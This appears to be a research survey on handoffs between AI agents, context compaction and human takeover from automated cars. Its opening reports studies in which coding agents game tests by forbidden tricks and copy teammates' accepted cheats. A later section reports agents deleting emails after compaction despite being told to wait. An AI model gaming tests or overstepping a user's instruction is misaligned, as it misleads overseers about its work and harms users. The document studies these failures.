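Programming agents sometimes cheat by making a test pass without solving the problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tricks such as returning the expected answer for that test. Cheating rose from 7% among agents working alone to 94% among those that saw in a shared file that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated.

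On a new problem, agents who continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat cheated again 70% of the time, while those who had seen none cheated 32% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Passing on only the notes thus seems to have kept most of the cheating habit from carrying over. Vaid did not test a fresh agent with the full conversation, so some of the difference may come from the change of agent rather than the shorter record.

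Notes offer less protection if the cheat is still in files the receiver can read. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. Deleting the cheat before the handoff seems safer than labelling it, although Vaid did not test that. Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

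### What coding tools pass on by default

Kiro, Codex and Claude Code all have a "/model" command that changes the model during a run. According to Ganz and colleagues, the new model receives the full history by default. That suits a user who switches to a cheaper model. But a user who switches to a stronger model because the cheaper one is stuck gets the arrangement that solved the fewest tasks in Ganz and colleagues' experiment.

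The alternatives take a little more effort. Opening a new session in the same folder with the original request keeps the files but drops the history. If the user undoes the edits first, this becomes a restart. The user can also ask the cheap model for a summary and paste it into the new session, which for the Claude pair cost less than half as much as passing on everything. Or they can leave the history in a log file that the receiver can search, as Li and colleagues did in some of their handoffs. In a new session, the user also has to repeat anything they told the cheap model along the way, such as which folder it must not touch.

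## Passing a long task through many handoffs

An agent that works on one program for two days may fill its context window ten times, and each compaction counts as a handoff. Subagents add more handoffs. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of that company's advice, describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. A project can also run in shifts, with a new agent starting each session from what the last one left.

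Cost also gives developers a reason to compact long before the context window is full. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured three open-weight models and found that generating text cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

### Summaries of summaries

Most agents that compact keep a running summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes this as

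*S*ₜ = *C*(*S*ₜ₋₁, Δₜ)

Here *S*ₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, Δₜ is everything that has happened since, and *C* is the step that merges them. The model reads each piece of raw history once and afterwards sees only its own summary of it.

Suppose the first summary of the shop's case explains that the carrier refused to change the address because a label already existed. The second shortens this to "address change failed", and the third leaves it out. Each cut is reasonable at the time, but if the label is later cancelled, nobody will know that the carrier can change the address.

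*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that an agent has to write its summary before it knows what it will need, and that each later compaction can only discard more. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of a coding agent, rewriting an account can also change what seems settled. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary affects the next. It also predicts that errors stay level if the system can go back to raw copies, but benchmarks rarely test either prediction.

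### Worlds with hidden rules

When an agent's note lacks something important, it is usually hard to tell whether the agent left it out or never worked it out. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by using 56 small text games, or "worlds", whose rules form a short list.

One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need by being off, dim, bright or blinking. The first button starts a timed operation. The second completes it, but only if the dials match and the player has made one further move in between. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the game stops. The player wins after four completions. The screen doesn't show these rules, and the agent doesn't know the goal. It has to work out both by watching how the lamps change and when games end.

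Each attempt is a "life", scored from 0 to 5 by how far the agent gets. The layout and starting values change between lives, so an agent can reuse only the rules, not a remembered route. The rules of every world fit into 300 characters, or about 50 words. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Liu used to check the worlds, won 95.8% of its lives when the designer gave it a note of that length explaining the rules, and 0.6% without one.

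Liu then compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row:

| Condition | Players | What each player gets | What the writer of a note can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One agent | Everything it has seen and written | No notes |
| Record relay | Eight agents | The screens and actions of all earlier lives | No notes |
| Compaction relay | Eight agents | A 300-character note | The screens and actions of all earlier lives |
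| Relay | Eight agents | A 300-character note | The previous note and the writer's own life |

Each condition differs from the one above it in only one way, so that difference causes the drop in score between them. Relay works like a running summary.

All six models scored 0.26 to 0.67 marks lower in Relay than in Memory over the last four lives. Between 19% and 48% of what a model learned with its full history was missing from the notes. GPT-6.1 Sol won 74% of these lives in Memory and 57% in Relay. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, its performance was closer to that of a single agent in its third life.

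### Where the knowledge goes missing

For three models, Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where that model had lost most. The losses in marks were:

| Model | Total loss | From changing the agent | From compressing once | From compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

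Liu detected no loss in performance from changing the agent, and Astra's fresh agents did slightly better than the one that had worked on the task throughout. Repeated compression reduced performance most for the two strongest models. A note of the same length, written with access to the full record, recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol. Terra recovered only 40%, apparently because it was also worse at summarising a long record.

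These percentages are probably a little high, because choosing the worlds with the largest losses selects for some bad luck as well as real difficulty. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol lost, or 61%.

In one world, Sol's Relay notes accumulated guesses about what had ended each life, whereas a writer with the full record found the rule. A correct fact in one of Sol's notes was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. At those rates, the share of correct facts would level off at about 56%. In Sol's notes, it levelled off at 50% after five lives.

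So the chain passed on conclusions well but was bad at reaching them. A writer who has seen only one life can't spot a rule that can be found only by comparing several, and the clues are gone before the next agent could use them. Sol lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds it could solve within two lives, but 1.01 in the 23 that took it more than four lives or that it never solved.

### Better instructions and longer notes

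Liu also tried to improve the notes without giving the writer more to read. These are Sol's scores on its ten worst worlds:

| How the writer made the note | Limit in characters | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 300 | 1.65 |
| Revise the inherited note | 300 | 1.98 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 | 1.57 |
| Plain request | 600 | 2.48 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 600 | 1.95 |
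| Plain request | 1,500 | 3.83 |
| Mark what is verified and record what is unexplained | 1,500 | 3.49 |
| Plain request, with the full record | 300 | 3.47 |

Allowing longer notes helped a great deal, probably because a longer note can include raw observations as well as conclusions. Instructions hardly helped, and some made things worse. Separating verified facts from guesses still makes sense in a case like the shop's, where the sender knows what it has checked, but adding a heading to the note doesn't help if the writer hasn't worked out the rule that belongs under it.

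### Chains of people

Liu's design follows an experiment with people that had a different result. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues put 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then left a message for the next player. The message box already contained the previous message, which the player could edit. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next person did.

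The chains reached about the same level as people who played alone with unlimited lives, using roughly as many lives. The median message grew from two sentences to six. Even when one player did badly, the message usually survived, and the next player could often beat the whole game.

This doesn't prove that people write better notes than models, because nobody has yet had people play Liu's worlds. Tessler and colleagues' players met the same levels as their predecessors, so they could pass on a route as well as the rules. They also had two lives to learn from and no 300-character limit. The difference does not seem to come from editing an inherited message, which raised Sol's score only from 1.65 to 1.98.

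### From toy worlds to real projects

A 300-character note is about 75 tokens, and even a short report from a subagent is about 13 times as long. Sol came fairly close to its Memory score of 4.24 with notes of only 1,500 characters. Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in real work.

In programming, the evidence points to much smaller losses. Belcak and colleagues compared agents that kept their full history with agents that summarised it after every single action and started a new context each time:

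| Model and benchmark | Full history | Compaction after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 84.3% |

The success rate barely changed, even though a run with dozens of actions is a longer chain than Liu's. These chains were easier for several reasons. Every new context began with the original task, and contexts typically peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. The earlier edits were still in the files, so the agent could often recover a forgotten detail with one command. The agent also had a bug report describing the problem, which Liu's agents had to discover for themselves. Repeated compression is probably most harmful in work like the hidden-rules worlds, such as tracing a fault that appears once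 a day, where the clues are scattered over many sessions and nobody can reproduce them at will.

Belcak and colleagues also compared ways of writing the summary. The best summaries focused on the remaining work rather than the history of the run. They contained the task almost word for word, what the agent was doing and planned to do next, the conditions for calling the task finished, and pointers to useful files.

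The savings are less certain than the success rates. Belcak and colleagues estimate that less drastic compaction at a set context length made long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but they assume that providers charge less for short contexts. At list prices, one such setting cut the cost of running SWE-bench Verified from $420 to $296 for Opus but raised it from $168 to $189 for Sol.

Success rates can also hide extra work. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Shuyu Liu (2026) cut an agent's context to a fifth by dropping older turns. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of its planning tasks, compared with 80% before the cut, a difference that could be chance. But its lookups rose from 21.0 to 63.9 as it retrieved information it had lost. In a household game where the agent could look around again, lookups did not rise sharply.

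### Instructions that disappear

An agent cannot recover an instruction by looking again if the instruction existed only in the conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "side constraints", which limit how an agent may do a task without being part of its goal. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction entirely, whereas the weakened blockers in office handoffs left some trace in the text.

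Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept 17% of side constraints on average. Wang and colleagues made many of the histories by joining separate conversations, which may make a stray instruction easier to overlook. But in real coding runs with constraints from the original bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6%. Summaries of shorter histories kept more, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one collection. Placing the instruction near the end or stressing its importance also helped, but neither reliably preserved it.

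Keeping the constraints in a separate list worked much better. A small model read each user message and copied any constraint into the list, which the software attached to the summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints, and the agents complied in 93 to 96% of the test questions. Wang and colleagues tested only one compaction, but later ones should not remove constraints from the list, since it stays outside the summary.

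Belcak and colleagues similarly protected the original request by repeating it in every new context, but this misses anything the user adds later. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps the request separate from the changing plan, and a reviewer checks the result against the request. This could also help with a problem reported in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, where agents more often carried on after compaction when they should have stopped.

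An agent can break an instruction even when the instruction is visible to it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The software should block deletions and payments until somebody approves them.

### Progress files, test lists and version history

AI companies that run agents for hours have moved much of the record out of the conversation and into files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a first session that prepares the project and later sessions that each make some progress and leave an update. AI Engineer (2026), the write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff, lists what the first session creates from a request such as "build a Slack clone":

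- a list of the features to build, with a flag for each that records whether it passes its tests
- a progress file
- a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code
- a script that sets up the program at the start of a session

A fresh agent reads the progress file and the Git history to learn the state of the task. If each session rewrote the progress file from the previous one, it would be a running summary with the weaknesses that Yibo Liu measured. Git and the tests compensate for this because earlier versions of the code remain available and the agent can rerun a test that the notes describe as passing. Git and the tests don't capture work that left no files behind, such as an approach the agent considered and rejected, so that work belongs in the progress file.

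Anthropic has since described a version in which three agents, one each for planning, building and evaluating, pass structured files between sessions. InfoQ (2026) reports runs of up to four hours. These are engineering accounts, not experiments, so they can't show how much each file contributes.

Some of the design also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks early when its context was nearly full, so Anthropic added resets that start a new context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses these resets as an example of how design assumptions can become outdated as models improve.

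### When splitting a task pays

Splitting a task keeps each context short but adds a loss at every handoff. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) works out when splitting is worth it. If a step fails with probability ε, the paper defines its risk as −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. The task's total risk *G* is the sum of the risks of its steps, and the task succeeds with probability *e*^−*G*.

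Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The figures are illustrative. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff note takes 300. A step with *c* tokens in context has a risk of 0.002 + 0.000005*c*, so the risk at step *t* is 0.007 + 0.002*t*. A step's chance of failing is then about 1% at the start, 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th. Each handoff adds a risk of 0.02.

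With 40 transactions, a single agent has a total risk of 40 × 0.007 + 0.002 × 820 = 1.92 and succeeds 15% of the time. Now suppose a new agent takes over after every five transactions. The first agent has a risk of 0.065. Each of the other seven has 0.0925, which includes 0.02 for the handoff and 0.0075 for the length of the note. The total is 0.7125, so the chain succeeds 49% of the time. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

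| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five | New agent every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 40 | 15% | 49% | 30% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 16% | 5% |

For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/*r*), where *h* is the risk of a handoff and *r* is the amount by which the risk grows at each step. Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. If a longer context did not raise the risk, splitting the task would only add the risk of handoffs. The same trade-off applies to a single agent that clears its context and starts again from a note.

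Anchan and Sen then had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, work through computer-generated ledgers. The failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. When a new agent took over every five transactions, the final balance was right in 64% of ledgers with 20 transactions, compared with 49% for a single agent. In ledgers with 100 transactions, the rates were 10% and 0%. Their own model predicted the chain's success rate to within nine percentage points, using a slightly more lenient measure of success, but they settled the details of the analysis only after the runs.

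The ledger was a favourable case for handoffs because the instructions told each agent to write down exactly what was needed, which was the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. The calculation also uses the same loss for every handoff, but Yibo Liu's chains lost the most when the writer did not yet know what mattered. If the complete state of a task fits into the message, a chain can be extremely long. Anchan and Sen cite a system that solved a million-step puzzle without an error by passing on the full position of the pieces each time.

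## How quickly and how well drivers take over from automation

A driver taking over from an automated car has no time to read the kind of notes that agents working in shifts can leave each other. Researchers have timed this handoff in well over a hundred experiments.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat watches a video. A crash blocks the lane 194 metres ahead. The car can't handle this alone, so it issues a takeover request. It will reach the crash in seven seconds, which is the driver's time budget. The takeover might go like this, with invented times for most of the steps:

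| Seconds after the request | Event | Distance to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The car beeps and shows a message | 194 m |
| 0.8 | The driver looks at the road | 172 m |
| 1.4 | The driver's hands reach the wheel | 156 m |
| 2.7 | The driver begins to steer deliberately | 119 m |
| 5.5 | The car is in the next lane | 42 m |
| 7.0 | The car passes the crash | 0 m |
| About 20 | Steering and speed are steady again | Past the crash |

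The takeover time here is 2.7 seconds. The other 4.3 seconds of the budget are the takeover buffer, in which the driver has to complete the manoeuvre.

The steps of a takeover overlap. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reviews 83 articles on takeovers and describes three processes that run in parallel. The eyes return to the road and scan it, the hands and feet return to the controls, and the driver works out what is happening and chooses a response. The takeover lasts as long as the slowest of the three. For example, a driver who is eating a sandwich may decide to change lanes before putting it down.

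### When the clock starts and stops

Many studies count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel, whichever happens first. These thresholds keep a hand settling on the wheel from counting as a takeover. Some other studies accept any input, while others use the press of a button or a steering acceleration above 5 degrees per second squared.

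Some studies stop timing as soon as the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues trace the difference in end points to the international standard, which ends the takeover time at "the start of manual driving". That phrase can mean either that the driver is physically ready or that the driver has begun to control the car. In the example above, the first reading gives 1.4 seconds and the second gives 2.7 seconds for the same takeover.

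The starting point for timing also varies. If the car makes no request, timing has to start from an event on the road, such as the car ahead braking. If the driver can see the obstacle before the request sounds, nobody can tell whether the obstacle or the request prompted the response.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It left out studies with two possible starting points and those that required a hand on the wheel. The 520 resulting takeover times had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each time is an average (or occasionally an adjusted median) for a group of drivers under one condition, so the range doesn't show how much individual drivers varied.

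The longest takeover time comes from an experiment where the car counted down for 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) reused the data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* and found no other takeover time above 8.7 seconds. Near the low end, drivers who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average.

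Zhang and colleagues compared conditions in three ways. They subtracted one group's mean from another's within the same study, which is the best evidence of cause because little else differed. They also correlated the means with 18 features across all the studies. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that uses all the data but allows each study its own baseline. The within-study comparisons gave these average differences:

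| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| A task with a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A chance to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
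| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

The starred rows come from five or fewer studies each.

All three methods show that drivers respond faster in more urgent situations. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a long takeover time often reflects choice rather than inability. This may also explain why age had no consistent effect, although older people generally react more slowly.

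The model's baseline prediction is a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, when the driver is doing a visual task with free hands. A handheld device multiplies the baseline by 1.26, to 2.71 seconds, and traffic that the driver has to take into account multiplies the baseline by 1.20. With both, the prediction is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds.

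Drivers holding an object take over more slowly because they have to find somewhere to put it. Experiments on real roads also show this, according to Jarosch, Gold and colleagues in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*. In calm traffic, drivers reading a magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 3.5 seconds for those playing Tetris on a mounted screen. Drivers who had turned round to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for those facing forward.

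A purely visual request is risky mainly because drivers can miss it. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which late detection raised the 95th percentile of reaction times, the time within which 95% of people had reacted, from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. They recommend requests that use more than one sense.

Drivers take over faster with practice, which suggests that the overall mean time is too low for everyday driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A car owner who gets a first takeover request after months of trouble-free driving is more like the slower, first-time participants.

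Studies disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, covers 51 studies and links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times rather than longer ones. McDonald and colleagues report a possible explanation from an analysis in which drivers were slowest at about 16 vehicles per kilometre. Drivers may see at once whether the next lane is free when the road is emptier or fuller than that, but have to work it out at densities in between.

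### Test drivers on public roads

Takeovers on public roads look much faster. In *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) studied 1,143 takeovers from field tests of autonomous cars in California between 2014 and 2017. The cars came from four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, so close to the fastest manufacturer's mean that most of the takeovers must come from the faster companies.

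These figures don't show that real drivers are more than twice as fast as people in simulators, because someone testing an autonomous car has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at once. In 377 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers were doing something else when they had to take over. Within those data, drivers took over faster at Level 2 (2.14 seconds), where they have to monitor the road, than at Level 3 and above (2.80 seconds).

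People may also take over more slowly in a simulator because a crash there can't injure them. Zhang and colleagues, who included nearly all simulator studies, expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads better than the exact times. The simulator figures are still the better guide for an owner watching a video in a Level 3 car.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover time covers only the period up to the start of the manoeuvre, so a driver who grabs the wheel after one second can still steer into a car in the next lane. Short takeover times are also common in emergencies, when drivers brake and steer harshly, so a low average may mean that the experiment put drivers in dangerous situations.

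Researchers therefore measure quality as well, though not always. When Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, assessed 107 candidate papers for a review, they had to exclude 21 because those papers measured no objective aspect of quality. The usual measures each have a weakness:

| Measure | What it records | Weakness |
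|---|---|---|
| Collisions | How many drivers crashed | Crashes can be too rare to compare conditions |
| Minimum time to collision | The shortest time in which the car would have hit the obstacle at its current speed | Braking abruptly can improve it |
| Peak acceleration and steering angle | How harshly the driver braked or steered | Some situations require a harsh response |
| Variation in lane position | How steadily the car kept its lane | It says little during a lane change |

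Drivers can't reliably judge how well they have taken over. In a simulator study by Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, 40 people had to take over and keep the car in its lane through a curve. In 69% of cases the car left the lane unintentionally, yet all but one participant said their takeover was successful. The average maximum drift was about 0.9 metres at 55 miles per hour and 2 metres at 65.

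After taking over, 78% of participants accelerated and steered instead of braking, and about a third of those later wrongly recalled that they had braked. Half of the participants never noticed the visual warning, although a sound accompanied it.

### What a longer budget buys

The later a driver responds, the harder they have to brake. If a driver at speed *v* starts braking with *r* seconds of the budget left, stopping before the obstacle takes a steady deceleration of *v*/(2*r*). At 100 km/h with a seven-second budget, a driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds needs 3.2 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. Braking after 5 seconds takes 6.9 m/s², close to an emergency stop. Braking after 6 seconds would take 13.9 m/s², more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver, so the driver can avoid the obstacle only by steering.

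When drivers have more time to take over, they use part of the extra time by responding later. Across time budgets from 3 to 30 seconds, McDonald and colleagues found that each additional second lengthened the takeover time by about 0.27 seconds, leaving roughly 0.7 seconds more for the manoeuvre. The relationship isn't always linear. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with 11 seconds, but was 3.08 seconds with 15.

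McDonald and colleagues list several studies in which shorter time budgets led to more crashes, harsher braking and steering, and less steady lane keeping. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that short budgets make takeovers worse. A list of studies that found an effect can make the effect look more consistent than a pooled result does. But some budgets are clearly too short, so the weak result is probably due partly to pooling experiments with different budgets and measures.

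Weaver and DeLucia found stronger evidence that other activities impair takeovers, particularly activities that need the same resources as driving, such as the eyes and hands. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no effect in the pooled data. But McDonald and colleagues found individual studies in which displays that suggested a manoeuvre led to safer braking decisions. In another study, the display blocked the view of the road and slowed drivers down.

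### When the car makes no request

In a silent failure, the automation stops working properly without issuing a takeover request. Often it can't issue one because the failed sensors are the ones that would have revealed the problem. A car that mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking will follow the seam, and the driver has to notice the error.

There is little evidence on silent failures. McDonald and colleagues rely mainly on an experiment in which the automation switched off either at a fixed time or after the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In the second case, which they treat as similar to a silent failure, drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it fully, during which a car at 100 km/h travels more than a kilometre.

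A second study compared cars that controlled only their speed with Level 2 cars, which also steered. In both, the automation failed without warning. After a complete failure, drivers of the Level 2 cars more often reached a point where they could no longer have avoided a crash. More capable automation may therefore leave drivers less prepared for its failures, though two studies are too few to establish this.

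A time budget doesn't help when the automation fails silently, because the budget starts only when the system issues a takeover request. The remedy has to be better fault detection or a driver who keeps watching, and Level 3 automation allows the driver not to watch.

### Planning for slow drivers

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. A time budget based on the average driver is therefore too short for a large share of drivers.

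Suppose individual takeover times have a mean *m* of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation *s* of 1.3 seconds, a spread typical of single experimental conditions. Suppose also that they follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The bell curve then has these parameters:

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = 0.209, so σ = 0.457

μ = ln *m* − σ²/2 = 0.889

The time within which a given share of drivers respond is *e*^(μ + *z*σ), where *z* is 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. This gives:

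| Budget set at | Length | Drivers who have not yet begun to steer or brake when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The mean | 2.7 s | 41% |
| The 95th percentile | 5.2 s | 5% |
| The 99th percentile | 7.0 s | 1% |

Assuming a symmetrical bell curve for the times themselves would put the 99th percentile at 5.7 seconds, which is 1.3 seconds too short.

A time budget of seven seconds, the 99th percentile of takeover times, is not safe because a driver who first touches the brake just as the budget runs out has already reached the obstacle. If the manoeuvre takes four seconds, a seven-second budget would leave about a third of drivers too little time to complete it. Covering 99% of drivers would require 11 seconds, and drivers would still have too little time in 1,000 of every 100,000 takeovers.

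Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a wider spread of times. If a handheld device makes every takeover time in the example 26% longer, the mean rises by 0.7 seconds and the 99th percentile by 1.8 seconds. A designer who looks only at averages will underestimate the device's effect.

The example is too pessimistic because drivers hurry when they see that time is short, but it is also too optimistic because study averages exclude people who never respond. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, since crashes depend on extreme cases that averages don't show.

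### How much time is enough

Experiments most often give drivers a time budget of seven seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz gives them ten. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations of between 5 and 15 seconds. They propose that the outcome, which includes comfort as well as safety, follows an inverted U as the budget grows. It is poor when the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, improves with a longer budget, levels off, and then slowly declines, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm or find it annoying.

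The rising side of the curve has much better support than the falling side. Liang and colleagues list recommendations from 11 experiments. In eight of them, the recommended budget was the longest tested or longer, so those experiments can't show when a budget becomes too long. In one experiment with budgets of up to 60 seconds, 10 seconds was considered enough for a safe and efficient takeover, but in another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review presents the curve as a starting point for research, without numerical values.

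Because takeover times vary so much, Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

In the reviewed studies, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budgets were an average of 6.0 seconds longer than that. Most of the budget is therefore for the time after the driver's first input.

The same researchers tested the idea in a simulator in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Each of the 57 drivers took over from the automation nine times at 100 km/h, with a seven-second time budget, and had to steer round a crash. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each takeover request, the drivers did a memory task of varying difficulty. Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking, larger steering movements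 and a stronger sense of risk. The memory task had smaller effects.

Takeovers that left a buffer of five to six seconds had the best results, and the researchers suggest that this may be the ideal length. But every driver had the same seven-second budget, so a buffer of that length means the driver took over within one to two seconds. The best results may therefore come from quick drivers or easy situations. The experiment didn't test whether a slow driver would do equally well with a longer budget.

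After each takeover, the drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked. From their answers, the researchers derived a rule for how much time to give a driver. It adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. This creates an odd drop just above 3 seconds, where a driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds but one predicted to need 3.1 gets only 8.40.

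Compared with a fixed budget of seven seconds, this rule reduced the average error in matching the drivers' wishes by 13%. That is a modest gain for a rule derived from the same drivers' answers, and none of them experienced an adapted budget.

A working system would also have to predict the takeover time before making the request. Ayoub and colleagues trained a model to do this, but they used group averages collected by Zhang and colleagues, and it is hard to tell from averages whether a particular driver is holding something. Ayoub and colleagues also cite an earlier model, based on six simulator experiments, with a typical error of 0.81 seconds. Cameras and sensors inside the car could help by showing where the driver is looking and what their hands are doing.

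Giving drivers more time to take over also requires the car to detect the problem earlier. At 130 km/h, ten seconds' warning means detecting a crash 361 metres away. If another car suddenly cuts in, the system can't give that much warning, so the automation has to brake or swerve by itself. Zhang and colleagues recommend prioritising longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles over new kinds of warning sound.

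### What applies to work at a desk

Driver takeover times don't carry over to desk work, partly because they include the time it takes to move hands and feet. Handoff records may still be useful at a desk, where the receiver has time to read them, even though extra information during a takeover didn't help drivers.

The skewed distribution probably does carry over. Suppose the shop's agent needs the manager's approval before the delivery van leaves at five. If the manager usually answers within ten minutes but sometimes spends an afternoon in meetings, asking at ten to five will often fail. The agent should plan for a slow answer and ask in the morning. If no answer comes, though, the order can usually wait for the next van, unlike a car approaching a crash.

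The speed of the first response is an equally poor measure of how well someone takes over office work. A colleague who opens a case after one minute and mistakenly sends a second refund a minute later has acted quickly but badly, like the driver who swerves into the next lane. Asking the colleague whether the takeover went well may not reveal the mistake, so the shop should check the refunds.

AI agents can also fail silently. An agent that misreads a customer's address and books the parcel won't ask for help, because it hasn't noticed the mistake. A colleague who steps in only when asked will first learn of the mistake from the customer.

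## People taking over knowledge work from an AI agent

Someone who takes over office work from an agent usually has more time than a driver, but also much more to find out. Suppose the shop asks an agent why customers are returning more lamps. The agent combines the order and return records, deletes 1,200 rows as duplicates, leaves out December and reaches its spending limit halfway through the charts. The analyst who has to finish the report needs to rebuild four things:

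- The goal. The manager wants to decide whether to drop a supplier, so a breakdown by supplier matters more than a chart by month.
- The current state. She needs to know which steps ran, and on which version of the records.
- The reasons. The agent may have left out December because of a warehouse strike, or because the file failed to load.
- What to trust. If some customers returned two identical lamps, the deleted rows included real returns, and every later figure is too low.

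*Omo* (2026), by a two-person team that runs several products with the help of agents, distinguishes keeping an agent's process running from "context recovery", which means reconstructing the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next action. The team found that starting agent work had become easier than keeping track of it.

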